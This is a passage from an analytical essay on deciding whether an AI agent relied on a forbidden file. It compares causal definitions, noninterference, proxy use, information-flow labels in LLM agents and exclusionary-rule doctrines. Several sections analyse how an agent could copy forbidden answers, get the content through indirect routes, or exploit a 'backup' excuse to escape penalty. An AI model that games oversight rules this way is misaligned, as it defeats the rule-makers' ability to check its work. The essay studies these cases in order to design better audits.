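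But the conclusions can't be certain if the tester has no way to reset the system. Google's system, for example, changes with every interaction. Whatever outputs the tester sees, a system that ignored its inputs could have produced them by coincidence, so no such test can prove that information flows. A similar argument shows that no such test can prove that information doesn't flow.

Statistics help with the first problem. Tschantz and colleagues started ten browsers and randomly chose five to visit car websites while the other five did nothing. All ten then collected advertisements from a newspaper's website, and they compared how many of each group's advertisements mentioned cars. Ten browsers can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. If visiting the car websites had no effect, each division would be equally likely to produce the largest difference, so the smallest possible p-value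 is 1/252, or about 0.004. They repeated the experiment 20 times and found a significant difference (p < 0.05) in 18 runs. When neither group visited the car websites, they found one in 20 runs, as expected by chance.

The results depended heavily on the choice of measurement and statistical test. Recording only whether each browser had seen any advertisement about cars gave no significant result in any of the 20 repetitions. The χ² test, a common alternative, gave a significant result in all 20, but also in 12 of the 20 comparisons where neither group had visited the websites. It assumes that observations are independent, but advertisements shown to the same browser probably aren't independent.

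A negative result is therefore weak evidence that there is no flow, since the tester may have varied the wrong input or measured the wrong output. Tschantz and colleagues say that ruling out a flow would require a theory of how the system works, because no experiment can try every measurement on every sequence of inputs.

Even a clear positive result doesn't show what happened on a particular occasion. Tschantz and colleagues compare their experiments to a drug trial in which every treated mouse dies and every untreated mouse lives. The scientist can conclude that the drug killed at least one mouse, and probably nearly all of them, but can't observe what would have happened to any particular mouse without it. Similarly, if an agent's answers differ between many random runs with and without the forbidden file, the file affects its answers in general, but it may not have affected the answer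 in dispute.

Some tests do work on a single occasion. Mapmakers sometimes add a street that doesn't exist, and if it turns up on a rival's map, the rival almost certainly copied. Tschantz and colleagues regard this as an experiment that needs no control group because its result is so unlikely to occur by chance. In the enzyme dispute, a peculiar mistake in both the Copenhagen team's notes and Claude's report would have been much better evidence of copying than matching discoveries, because two teams studying the same viruses could both find the same genes.

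### Proxy use

An agent might obey a ban on one source and infer the same information from another. In 2012 the retailer Target drew criticism for using customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant, then marketing baby products to them. A rule against using medical records would not have prevented this. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives a definition that covers such cases.

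They look for an intermediate calculation in the program that is closely associated with the protected information and also affects the output. Let Z be the protected information. We split the program into p₁, which computes an intermediate value U, and p₂, which combines U with the program's other inputs to produce the output. The association between U and Z is

d(U, Z) = 1 − [H(U|Z) + H(Z|U)] / H(U, Z)

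H(U|Z) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about U once we know Z, and H(U, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The association is 1 if U and Z determine each other and 0 if they are independent. It has to account for how well each predicts the other, because otherwise a customer's entire purchase history would be a perfect proxy for anything we could predict from it.

To measure influence, we draw two people at random, with inputs V and V′. We run p₂ on the first person's inputs, but swap in the second person's intermediate value, and find how often the output changes:

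ι(p₁, p₂) = Pr[p₂(V, p₁(V)) ≠ p₂(V, p₁(V′))]

A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some intermediate value has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

In one of their examples, a retailer hides its use of pregnancy by also sending advertisements for baby products to people who are not pregnant and rarely look at advertisements. Consider a similar scheme with made-up numbers, where half the customers are pregnant and, independently, half look at advertisements. Let U be 1 if a customer's purchases suggest pregnancy and 0 otherwise, and suppose U is correct for 90% of pregnant customers and 90% of non-pregnant customers. The retailer sends the advertisement if U = 1 and the customer looks at advertisements, or if U = 0 and the customer doesn't.

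Half of the pregnant customers get the advertisement, and so do half of the others. Someone who only checked whether pregnant customers got it more often would find nothing. But the intermediate value gives the scheme away:

- H(U|Z) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469, and H(Z|U) is the same.
- H(U, Z) ≈ 1 + 0.469 = 1.469.
- d(U, Z) ≈ 1 − 0.938/1.469 ≈ 0.36.
- Two random customers have different values of U half the time, and changing U always reverses the decision, so ι = 0.5.

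In one of their case studies, Datta and colleagues describe proxy use with both thresholds at 0.1 as relatively strong, and this retailer is well above both. If the retailer used U for only one customer in ten and ignored it for the rest, the association would stay at 0.36 but the influence would fall to 0.05. If it chose customers by purchases unrelated to pregnancy, the association would be 0, however much those purchases affected the decision.

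Their case studies also show why removing a source may not be enough. They trained a model to predict people's incomes without data on who was married, and found that it used relationship status as a proxy. When they removed relationship status and retrained the model, it used a new proxy for marriage that combined age, sex and capital losses. They could remove this proxy by replacing part of the model with a constant.

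Proxy use is a poor test for our forbidden file, though. Suppose the file always contains the right answer, and an honest agent never opens it but always calculates correctly. The agent's result matches the file and determines what the agent delivers, so it is a perfect proxy for the file's content, and the honest agent counts as using the file. The definition requires the intermediate value to match the protected information but not to come from it.

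Datta and colleagues leave such cases to human judgment. In a model that predicted students' grades, for example, study time was a proxy for alcohol use, but they suggest this was acceptable because study time is clearly relevant to grades. Someone judging our honest agent would have to know how it got its answer, which is what we wanted to find out.

They also prove that a definition of proxy use can't be based only on what a program outputs for each input. Such a definition can't meet all four of these conditions:

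- A program that is directly influenced by Z uses Z.
- This doesn't change if we replace Z with an exact calculation of Z from the other inputs.
- Nor does it change if we add or remove an input that the program ignores.
- A program whose inputs are independent of Z doesn't use Z.

An example with two coins shows the conflict. Let A and B be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let Z be 1 exactly when they differ. A program that reads A and Z and outputs 1 exactly when they differ is directly influenced by Z. If the program instead calculates Z from A and B, its output always equals B, so it ignores A and we can remove A as an input. We have only replaced Z with an exact calculation and removed an ignored input, so the program should still count as using Z. But its only remaining input, B, is independent of Z, so the program should also count as not using Z.

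Datta and colleagues avoid the conflict by examining the steps in the program as written. Two programs that give the same output for every input can therefore get different verdicts. Their software works on decision trees, linear models and other systems whose steps are fairly easy to list, unlike those of a large language model.

### Why almost every useful agent fails

The main objection to noninterference is that it forbids ordinary programs that nobody would want to ban. Smith gives three examples: a password checker that rejects a guess reveals that the guess was wrong, an encrypted message depends on the original, and census totals depend on individual answers that are supposed to be private.

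An agent with a forbidden file is in much the same position. The file can affect the agent if its name appears in a list of files, or if a colleague who has read it answers a question. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) points out that even a refusal can inform the agent. In the enzyme dispute, the Copenhagen work would count as an influence if one scientist had heard about it and given Claude slightly different directions as a result. An employer who insisted on strict noninterference would have to keep the agent away from everything the file had affected.

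Security researchers have responded by allowing some flows. One method is declassification, in which a programmer marks where secret information may become public. Smith mentions a program for playing poker without physical cards that uses declassification to treat encrypted secrets as public. Declassification is risky if the programmer is careless or malicious, because every exception is a possible leak.

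Rushby's version allows information to flow only through named channels. In a device that encrypts messages, for example, an action on the private side may affect the public side only if the encryption unit, or a bypass that carries the message headers, acts in between.

Similarly, an employer could let a colleague read the forbidden file and tell the agent which formula to use, while forbidding every other route from the file to the agent. The employer would then have decided that a hint about method is acceptable, without needing a definition of causation. But the policy restricts only the route, so the colleague could still read out the answer. Rushby notes that specifying what the intermediate components must do is a separate problem.

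Another approach limits how much information gets through. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. Rejecting one guess leaves 9,999 possibilities, which reveals log₂(10,000/9,999), or about 0.00014 bits. This seems a good reason to tolerate password checkers. The approach works less well for forbidden answers, because one bit is enough to give away the answer to a yes-or-no problem, while an agent could take thousands of bits about the file's formatting and learn nothing useful. Smith also warns that it is hard to allow small leaks without letting a malicious program exploit them to leak too much.

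### Tracking labels in language-model agents

In much of the recent work on AI agents, software around the language model labels each piece of data by its source and checks the labels before the agent takes an important action, such as sending an email. Researchers designed these systems mainly to protect private data and to stop untrusted text from taking control of an agent. The same systems could presumably track a "forbidden file" label.

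The hard part is deciding which labels the model's output should have. If an ordinary program adds two numbers, the sum gets only the labels of those numbers. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that there is no comparable method for language models, so we have to assume that any input could have affected the output. In the basic agent described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), each new message adds its label to a running total, and the agent's later actions and answers carry all the labels collected so far. Once such an agent has seen the forbidden file, everything it produces has the file's label, even a calculation it would have done identically without the file, which is an even more severe form of label creep.

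Several methods can reduce the problem. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a system called CaMeL separates the agent's control flow from the data it handles, which restricts how outside data can influence the agent's actions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes related systems that replace data with variables, which the software can track separately, and others that ask a language model to inspect a record of the agent's work. It reports that using variables or running the model several times makes agents substantially slower. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labeling outputs with how much information they carry about each source, and having a human approve some actions.

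*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* mentions a method that seems especially suitable for prohibitions. It identifies the messages that influenced a response and then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful and may have fewer labels. An employer could similarly remove the forbidden file from the agent's context and have it answer again. Whether the first answer relied on the file would then matter much less, because the agent would deliver the second answer instead. The employer would also have to remove anything the agent wrote after reading the file, since those notes might contain the answer.

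An experiment can provide good evidence that a file affects an agent's answers, but not that it has no effect. Labels have roughly the opposite weakness. If they cover every route into the model's context, a missing label shows that the file's content did not reach the model during the task. When the label is present, the content may still have made no difference to the answers.

Such labels also don't cover what a model learned in training. In the enzyme dispute, they might have shown whether the agents saw the Copenhagen team's files during their search, but they would not have shown whether Claude had learned about the system through training on earlier conversations with the team, which Anthropic denied.

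## How the definitions judge backups, agreeing sources, switches and side channels

The four views disagree even on very small examples, as the seven cases from the beginning show. As before, R stands for reading the forbidden file, W for doing the calculation and Y for delivering a correct answer. FR and FW show whether the delivered answer came from the file or the calculation.

The table shows whether reading the file was a cause of success. In (g) the agent never read the file, so the last column is about the file's content, which reached the agent through a log.

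| Definition | (a) Sole source | (b) Agreeing sources | (c) File used first | (d) File read but unused | (e) Calculation skipped | (f) Switch between methods | (g) Indirect source (content) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Updated Halpern–Pearl | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Yes | Part | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
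| Beckers–Vennekens | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual NESS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Productive causation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Noninterference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Purpose view | Depends on motive | Depends on motive | Depends on motive | Depends on motive | Depends on motive | Depends on motive | Only if the agent knew |

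"Part" means that reading and calculating are a cause only together. For noninterference, "Yes" means that in at least one context, reading can change whether the agent succeeds. The noninterference entries for (b), (c) and (d) assume that the agent doesn't calculate in some contexts. The Beckers–Vennekens row leaves out their timing condition.

The updated Halpern–Pearl definition and counterfactual NESS (CNESS) agree on every case, and so does the modified Halpern–Pearl definition if we count parts of causes as causes. To choose among them, we need other examples, such as the obedient henchman and the gun that nobody fired. Every row based on the equations has the same verdict for (e) and (f).

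### Reading the file without using it

In (d), the agent reads the file and also finishes its own calculation, and the calculation takes priority (FW = W; FR = R and not W). Since R and W are both 1, FW is 1 and FR is 0. To apply the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, we set R to 0. FW stays at 1 whether or not we hold it fixed, so the agent still succeeds, and reading the file is not a cause of its success.

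It is not part of a larger cause either. The agent fails only if FW becomes 0, so a joint cause must include W or FW. Each of these is already a cause by itself (for W, we hold FR at 0), so the minimality condition excludes the reading.

Under the updated definition, the agent did not rely on the file either. If the agent had not calculated, its success would have depended on reading the file. But the definition also requires the agent to succeed when we set FR back to its actual value of 0, and the agent then fails because it has no answer from either source. The production definitions give the same result, because the only path from reading to success goes through FR, which was 0 and would have been 0 without the reading. The agent in (d) therefore broke a rule against reading the file, but not a rule against using it.

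Noninterference gives the opposite verdict, because on a day when the agent didn't calculate, it would deliver the file's answer.

An auditor may struggle to recognise (d). If we substitute the equations for FR and FW into the equation for Y, cases (b), (c) and (d) all become Y = R or W. Only a record of which answer the agent delivered distinguishes them.

Lee and Bareinboim give an example in which Alice and Bob each upload a file to a server, Alice first. If the server keeps the first file it receives, only Alice's upload is a cause of what it stores. If it keeps the last, only Bob's is, and if it keeps both, both are. But if we record only that some file arrived, all three policies look like two agreeing sources. An agent with two answers also has some policy for choosing between them, and we can't identify that policy from a log that records only success.

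When the log doesn't record which answer the agent delivered, an auditor could apply the "principle of presumption" that Dyrkolbotn (2017) defends in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*. Under this principle, we should treat a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that it was. In one example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, Jane is part of the cause of his death if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, but not if Julie could have given nothing. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's contribution should depend on what else Julie could have done.

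Under this principle, an auditor who found two matching answers would treat the case as (b) unless evidence showed that the delivered answer came from the calculation. The file would then count as a cause under most of the definitions.

Even a log showing that the agent delivered its own calculation may not be enough. Suppose the agent compares the two answers and would have switched to the file's answer if they had differed. With F = 1 if the file's answer is correct, the equation is

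Y = (R and F) or (W and not R).

Once this agent reads the file, it always delivers whatever answer the file contains. Its success depends on the file's content in the but-for sense, since a wrong answer in the file would have made it fail. The agent in (d) would have ignored a wrong answer, so "read but unused" is partly a claim about what the agent would have done with different content.

The purpose view also has difficulty with (d). Suppose the agent gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 1 for opening the file, and its calculation works on 8 days out of 10. Before it knows whether today's calculation will work, it can expect 10 − 1 = 9 points if it opens the file and 8 if it doesn't, so it opens the file as insurance. If we guaranteed success on the days when the calculation fails, the agent would get 10 points without opening the file, so it would no longer open it. Under Ward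 and colleagues' definition, the agent therefore reads the file in order to succeed on those days only, and on a day like (d), when the calculation works, it does not intentionally cause its success by reading. Under Tschantz and colleagues' definition, it reads the file in order to succeed every day, because opening the file is part of its plan.

### Skipped calculations and harmless switches

The agent in (e) skips its calculation because it has read the answer (W = not R; Y = R or W), while the agent in (f) only learns the name of a permitted formula (M1 = R; M2 = not R; Y = M1 or M2). Most people would object much more to the agent in (e).

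Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, reading the file is a cause in both cases, because we can hold the unused method (W or M2) at 0 while setting R to 0. It is also a cause in both cases under CNESS.

Under the Beckers–Vennekens definition and productive causation, which do not count switches as causes, neither agent relied on X. Lee and Bareinboim point out that any definition that rules out causation for switches must also rule it out for a backup described this simply, because the two cases have the same equations.

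One might object that (e) leaves out something important: the agent could calculate. Let A be 1 if it can, and replace the equation for W with

W = A and not R.

A is 1, so everything that actually happened stays the same. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, sets out the standard models of a switch and of a backup that never has to act. The models differ in that only the backup has a variable of its own.

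Adding A changes two verdicts. Under productive causation, reading the file is now a cause. A can be a witness, unlike W, because A stays the same when we set R to 0. The agent fails if it neither reads the file nor is able to calculate, but it doesn't fail if only one of these is missing. The production condition holds because an arrow leads directly from R to Y. The asymmetry condition also holds, because making an agent read the file when it hasn't done so can't make it fail.

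The noninterference verdict changes too, because in a context where the agent can't calculate the answer, its success depends on reading the file. The other verdicts stay the same. Under the but-for test and the Beckers–Vennekens definition, the agent still did not rely on the file, because it would have calculated the answer without it.

Lee and Bareinboim seem to reach the opposite result in an appendix. In their version of the rock-throwing story, Billy is ready to throw but holds back when he sees Suzy throw, and they conclude that Suzy's throw is not a cause of the bottle breaking. Their model treats Billy's readiness as a background variable, and background variables can't be witnesses. If we make his readiness an ordinary variable, their algorithm returns "cause". The verdict on our agent likewise depends on whether we treat its ability to calculate as part of the background. Noninterference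 doesn't have this problem, because it already covers every setting of the background variables.

We can use this to condemn the agent in (e) and clear the one in (f) only if we describe one backup in more detail than the other. Case (f) also has a backup, the ability to run the simulation. If we add a variable for it, reading the formula's name also becomes a cause under productive causation.

Adding F as well reverses the verdict on (e) again, as it did earlier for the agent in (c). The equations reduce to

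Y = (R and F) or (A and not R).

This has the same form as Lee and Bareinboim's multiplexer switch example, in which a control signal selects one of two inputs. The file's correctness is still a but-for cause, because the agent skipped its calculation and would have failed if the file had been wrong.

Testing the file's content would therefore still flag the agent in (e), but it might also flag the agent in (f), because if the file had named the wrong formula, the agent in (f) might have applied it and failed.

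We could also use norms to decide which backups to set aside. Beckers discusses seven definitions by the philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, and the latest ones let us set a backup aside only if it is "deviant", for example because it breaks a moral norm. In the story of the trainee assassin, the supervisor's readiness to kill is deviant, so the trainee's shot counts as a cause of the death. Beckers then continues the story in a hospital, where a trainee surgeon saves the victim while a supervisor stands ready to operate. The equations are the same, but readiness to operate breaks no norm, so the trainee's operation would not count as a cause of the victim's survival.

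The forbidden file case resembles the hospital case. Because an agent's readiness to do its own calculation is proper, we could not set that backup aside, and the agent in (e) would therefore be cleared of relying on the file.

Halpern uses norms differently and would ignore imagined situations that are less normal than what actually happened. For a railway switch, it is strange to hold "the train takes the left track" at 0 while setting the switch to the left, so flipping the switch need not count as a cause. But in (e), we have to imagine a capable agent that has no answer and still doesn't calculate, which seems just as strange. If we ignore that situation, we conclude that the agent that copied the answer did not rely on it.

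Cases (e) and (f) differ in what the file gave the agent. The rule-writer could decide which content is allowed, for example by permitting names of methods but not answers. The cases can also differ under the purpose view, if the first agent opened the file to avoid the work and the second opened it for an unrelated reason. If the second agent also opened it to save work, it would have no excuse under that view.

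### Other routes from the file to the agent

In (g), the agent never read the file, so reading it can't be a cause under any of the definitions of actual causation. Reading also doesn't appear in the equations (L = C; Y = L), so access doesn't violate noninterference. The file's content reached the agent through the log and is a cause under all of those definitions.

A ban on opening the file therefore leaves the agent free to get the same content elsewhere. Suppose the agent asks a colleague to paste the file into the log, and let Q be 1 if it asks, so that L = Q and C. The request is then a but-for cause of success. Someone enforcing a rule about access might reasonably treat the request as a violation, although the agent never opened the file. An agent that didn't recognise the content would be harder to blame if the colleague had pasted it without being asked.

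The sleeping disk that woke when the agent opened the file (W = R; Y = W) is a side channel, and it creates the opposite problem. Reading the file is a cause of success under every definition of actual causation in the table, and it also violates noninterference. Only the purpose view can clear the agent, and only if the agent didn't open the file to wake the disk. The variables don't show whether reading the file supplied an answer or just a working disk. To clear this agent using equations, we would have to add a variable for the content it took from the file and test that variable instead of R.

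### How an agent can use a backup as an excuse

Suppose again that a correct answer is worth 10 to the agent and the effort of calculating subtracts 4. An honest agent gets 6, and one that copies from the file gets 10. If the test for reliance clears the copying agent whenever it *could* have calculated the answer, it faces no penalty for copying. The rule then gives capable agents, which could obey it most easily, no reason to do so.

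The but-for test, the Beckers–Vennekens definition and productive causation all allow this in (e) as originally modelled. The agent doesn't even have to prepare a backup, because its own skill is one. The but-for test also excuses the agents in (b) and (c).

Making the test as strict as possible would create other problems. An employer who insisted on noninterference would have to reject the work of the agent in (d), which calculated its answer correctly and delivered it. If the test covered every output, an agent could fail because a glimpse of the file in a preview pane changed the wording of its work. Careful agents might then avoid folders they need. Someone who wanted to discredit an agent's work could also paste the forbidden answer into a message the agent had to read.

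Beckers gives a reason to be stricter about backups than about other parts of a model. We may not be confident that every detail of the model is right, and ignoring a backup means considering a simpler model that allows more possible outcomes. The claim that our agent would have calculated the answer is often the least certain part of the model, because we saw the agent read the file but did not see it calculate.

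### Independent source and inevitable discovery

American courts face a similar problem. When the police find evidence through an unlawful search, the exclusionary rule generally bars prosecutors from using it. Two exceptions apply when the police also had a lawful route to the same evidence. One requires that they actually took that route, and the other requires only that they would have taken it.

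The first exception is the independent source doctrine, which the Supreme Court's opinion in *Murray v. United States* (1988, FindLaw text) traces to the early twentieth century. In that case, officers entered a warehouse, which the lower courts assumed was unlawful, and later searched it with a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the evidence can be used if the later search was "wholly independent of the initial illegal entry" (*Murray v. United States*, English text in the Taiwanese Judicial Yuan's edition). The search would not be independent if what the officers saw the first time had prompted them to seek the warrant.

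The legitimate source can also come first. *§ 20.07 "Fruit of the Poisonous Tree" Doctrine*, from a legal treatise, describes police who learn a witness's name from a diary in a lawful search and then find the same name in another document during an unlawful one. The witness can testify because the police already had the name. An agent that finishes its calculation before opening the file is in the same position as the police, because it already has its answer.

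The second exception is inevitable discovery, which the Supreme Court adopted in *Nix v. Williams* (1984). Police had improperly persuaded a suspect to lead them to a murdered girl's body while a search party was approaching the area. According to the Judicial Yuan's *Nix v. Williams (Williams II)*, the Court held that prosecutors can use such evidence if they show "by a preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) that the police would have found it lawfully.

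Inevitable discovery excuses conduct much like (e). NC Criminal Law's *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule* describes officers who found a pawn receipt in an unlawful search of a suspect's home. The receipt led them to a pawn shop's records, which showed that the suspect had bought a pistol. The judge admitted those records because officers in firearms cases routinely checked official files, which would have led them to the same shop. They hadn't made that check because they already knew from the receipt where to look, just as the agent in (e) skipped the calculation because it had read the file.

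The independent source doctrine would excuse the agent in (d), whose delivered answer came from a calculation it would have done anyway, but not the agent in (e), because it never did the calculation. The agent in (c) could probably still hand in the answer it calculated, even though it delivered the one from the file. Inevitable discovery would excuse the agent in all three cases if it would certainly have calculated the answer.

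The two doctrines also give agents different incentives. If an agent that copies is excused only when it has also calculated the answer independently, it must still do the calculation. That reduces its payoff by 4, leaving at most 6, the same as an honest agent gets. If it is excused whenever it *would* have calculated the answer, it can skip the calculation and get the full 10.

The defendants in *Murray* similarly worried that the doctrine would encourage officers to search first and get a warrant afterwards. The Court disagreed, reasoning that these officers would later have the harder task of proving that their unlawful entry had not influenced the warrant. That reply works better for the independent source doctrine than for inevitable discovery. It also depends on the lawful step being a small burden compared with the risk of losing the evidence. A records check may take an officer a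 few minutes, but the calculation may be our agent's entire task.

In *Nix*, the Court admitted the evidence for a reason close to the but-for test. It reasoned that the police should be in "the same, not a worse, position" that they would have been in if they had done nothing wrong (FindLaw's text of the opinion). The Court also rejected a version of the purpose view, because it did not require prosecutors to prove that the police had acted in good faith. To limit speculation, it required proof based on "demonstrated historical facts capable of ready verification or impeachment". Not everyone thought this was enough, and a law-review article on the case, *Nix v. Williams*, is subtitled "Conjecture Enters The Exclusionary Rule".

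Cases that mix lawful and unlawful information are harder. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* concerned a search warrant based partly on information from an unlawful search, although the remaining information was enough to justify the warrant. We could test an agent's reasoning the same way, by deleting the forbidden evidence and checking whether the rest supports the conclusion. If it does, the conclusion was justified without the forbidden evidence, but this doesn't show that the agent would have reached it without that evidence.

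The comparison with the law is limited because both doctrines determine whether prosecutors can use the evidence, and neither makes the original search lawful. A rule-maker can also separate these questions by punishing an agent for opening the file but accepting its answer if the agent had an independent calculation.

### Choosing which error to risk

The choice depends first on what the rule is meant to protect. *Murray* and *Nix* balance deterring the police against letting juries see evidence, and a rule about a file may have neither aim. *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* (2014) discusses an assassin who has a backup. The assassin is a full cause of the death on the production view but not a cause on the dependence view. The paper suggests that the right choice may depend on why we are asking, for example to assign responsibility or to reduce murders.

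If the rule exists to make the agent do its own work, as in an exam, the agent in (e) has done what the rule was meant to prevent. CNESS, or the modified Halpern–Pearl definition with parts of causes counted, would fit that rule best, together with a list of permitted hints. If the file is confidential and nothing in it may affect a published result, noninterference is a better fit, with the published text as the output. If the employer only wants to know whether the agent can manage without the file in future, the but-for test is roughly the right one.

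The cost of each mistake matters too. Let p be the probability that the agent relied on the file in the way the rule forbids. Let m be the cost of excusing an agent that did, and c the cost of condemning one that didn't. Condemning the agent has the lower expected cost if (1 − p)c is less than pm, which means that

p > c / (c + m).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, the standard that *Nix* applies to proof of a lawful backup. But one mistake may be much worse than the other. An employee could lose a job over a false finding, while an AI agent may only have to run the task again without the file. If rerunning the task does 4 units of harm and accepting copied work does 36, it makes sense to reject the work whenever the probability of copying is above 4/(4 + 36), or 10%.

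The rule-maker must also decide who has to prove that a backup existed. In *Nix*, the burden falls on the prosecution, whose side broke the rule and now wants to benefit from the evidence. Dyrkolbotn's principle has a similar effect, because it requires independent evidence before we treat a possible cause as preempted. Together, these suggest a workable compromise for a rule against using a file, in which an agent that has opened the file counts as having relied on it unless a record shows that it calculated the answer independently. An untested ability to calculate the answer would not be enough. This would still condemn some honest agents whose records were incomplete, so it is sensible only where such records are easy to keep.

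In the enzyme dispute, Anthropic's denial that it had trained Claude on user transcripts was closer to a claim of independent source. Shipman's remark that many researchers already knew about such systems would better support a claim of inevitable discovery. If a new group of agents found the same system without access to the Copenhagen team's work, it would be more plausible that the original agents would have found it anyway. But showing that the original agents did find it independently would require records of what they had seen and how they reached their result.

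## Whether the verdict depends on who builds the model

Programmers advise each other to "depend on interfaces, not implementations", a rule that resembles a ban on a file. It means that code may rely on what another piece of software promises to do, but not on how it does it. Koppel and Jackson (2020) conclude in *Demystifying Dependence* that it is possible to check objectively whether a program follows this advice, but only after someone has made choices that the program itself does not determine.

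Adding one variable, for an agent's ability to calculate or for the correctness of a file, reversed some of the verdicts on copying. If auditors enforcing a prohibition can choose the verdict by choosing the variables, a formal definition of causation gives little protection against a biased auditor.

### Three choices behind "A depends on B"

Koppel and Jackson describe a company that adds an analytics library to its app and puts all calls to the library behind a wrapper to avoid depending on it. Later the company finds that the library uses too much bandwidth, switches to another one, and only has to change the wrapper. This raises the question of how replacing the library could make a difference if the app didn't depend on it. Koppel and Jackson answer that dependence belongs to the properties of a program rather than to the program itself. The app's bandwidth use depended on the library's,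 but its correct functioning did not depend on the library's functions.

Someone also has to choose a semantics, a formal account of what a program does. Suppose an app uses the database PostgreSQL, but only through queries that any other database would answer the same way. In a semantics of execution, the app depends on PostgreSQL, because PostgreSQL's code has to run for the app to get its results. The app doesn't depend on PostgreSQL in a logic for proving programs correct, because the proof needs only the standard that all these databases follow. The verdict could differ in a similar way for a forbidden file. If an agent copies a mathematical proof from the file, the agent's conduct depends on the file, but the validity of the proof doesn't.

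The remaining choice is which changes to allow. If we may replace any module with one that crashes the whole program, everything depends on everything else. Koppel and Jackson therefore require a "super-specification", a list of the changes that count as valid. Suppose a program tends to crash when a piece of text is longer than 1,000 characters, and we want to know whether the length causes the crash. If the program stores the length separately, we could overwrite that number. The program would then crash because the number no longer matched the text, so we would learn nothing about the original bug.

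They show with a small example that the verdict on the same code can differ depending on which changes are permitted. One module sets a number to 1, but its interface guarantees only that the number will be 1, 2 or 3. A second module doubles the number and must produce a result below 10. If we may replace the first module only with code that meets the guarantee, the result is always 2, 4 or 6, so the second module does not depend on the first module's implementation. If we may change the guarantee itself, the number could be 5 and the result 10, which is too high, so the second module does depend on the first module's interface.

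### Fallbacks and majority votes

Koppel and Jackson's definition of dependence, their Definition 6.1, adapts the Halpern–Pearl approach to programs. It treats a run of a program as a trace, a sequence of actions that each lead from one state to the next. An action a in a trace t causes a property φ if:

- a occurs in t.
- φ is true of t.
- There is a permitted replacement a′ for a, and a set w′ of permitted replacements for other actions, such that φ is false in the resulting trace.
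- No replacement in w′ is itself a cause of φ in any trace.

The replacements in w′ need not match anything that happened, so the definition is closer to the updated Halpern–Pearl version than to the modified one.

Koppel and Jackson apply Definition 6.1 to an app that uses one service and falls back on a slower one if the first fails. When the first service works, the app's success depends on it, because the app would fail if both services failed. The fallback isn't a cause, because it never ran. Under a definition closer to the but-for test, success would depend only on the two services together. The agent that skips its calculation because it has read the answer fits the same structure, so Definition 6.1 would count it as relying on the file.

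They found no other realistic software example that needed extra replacements, and they suspect that even this one does not need them. If the services take payments, the bill shows which one the app used, so a more detailed outcome, "the payment went through this service", would depend on the service in the ordinary but-for sense.

In another of their examples, five controllers vote on whether a robot turns left or right. The controllers use different algorithms but always agree, so changing one cannot alter the robot's course. In the main text, Koppel and Jackson say that the robot's moves depend on any three controllers together, and that each controller is only part of a dependence. But they explain in a footnote that under Definition 6.1, which covers only single actions, each controller is a cause by itself, with a degree of responsibility of 1/3. An agent that took a vote among five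 agreeing sources, one of them forbidden, would therefore have relied on the forbidden source, or on a group that included it.

### A line that the program never used

Koppel and Jackson could not agree on the right verdict for this short program:

```
1: a = 1
2: b = 1
3: if a is 1
4:     then x = a
5:     otherwise x = b
```

The program runs line 4 and ends with x = 1. Line 1 is a cause of this result under Definition 6.1, because x becomes 2 if we change the line to a = 2 and force the program to run line 4. Line 2 is also a cause, even though the program never read b in the actual run, because we can change the line to b = 2 and force the program to run line 5.

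Line 2 arguably counts because it interferes with attempts to change x by changing a, and because a tool listing every line that might affect x would include it. But no data passed from line 2 to x, which is a reason not to count it. Koppel and Jackson could have excluded it by allowing extra replacements only if they restore the original path through the program. They found that restriction hard to justify, since two runs can follow the same path and still behave very differently.

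Now let a be an agent's own calculation and b an answer from a forbidden file, which the agent would deliver only if its calculation failed a check. The calculation passes, and the agent delivers it. Most people would say that the agent didn't use the file's answer. Yet the two definitions that seemed best suited to a ban on copying give the opposite verdict on this model, if it includes a variable for which branch the program takes:

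- Under CNESS, b = 1 is a cause. Together with a = 1 it guarantees that x = 1 whichever branch the program takes, and a = 1 alone does not.
- Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, b = 1 is part of a cause. Changing b and the branch together changes x, and neither change is enough alone.

Both verdicts reverse if we add variables for what each branch delivers. The file's branch delivered nothing and would have delivered nothing whatever b was, so b is no longer a CNESS-cause. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, we can hold "the file's branch delivers nothing" fixed and switch the branch. That now changes x without changing b, so the minimality condition excludes b. Both models describe the program accurately, so accuracy can't be the only requirement for a model.

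### Trusted bases and the limits of program text

Engineers sometimes write down in advance which parts of a system they will take for granted. These parts, which must work correctly for the whole system to be safe, are called its trusted base. In Koppel and Jackson's version, a trusted base is sound for a property if the property holds in every run and, when only actions outside the base may change, none of those actions causes the property to hold.

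Their example is a protocol for sending a file over an unreliable network. The sender computes a checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents. The receiver writes the file to disk, computes a checksum from the copy and sends it back. If the two checksums differ, the sender tries again. As long as both computers calculate and compare checksums correctly, the accuracy of the copy does not depend on the network. However, the network would be a cause if we allowed a change in which it damages the copy and then happens to return the right checksum.

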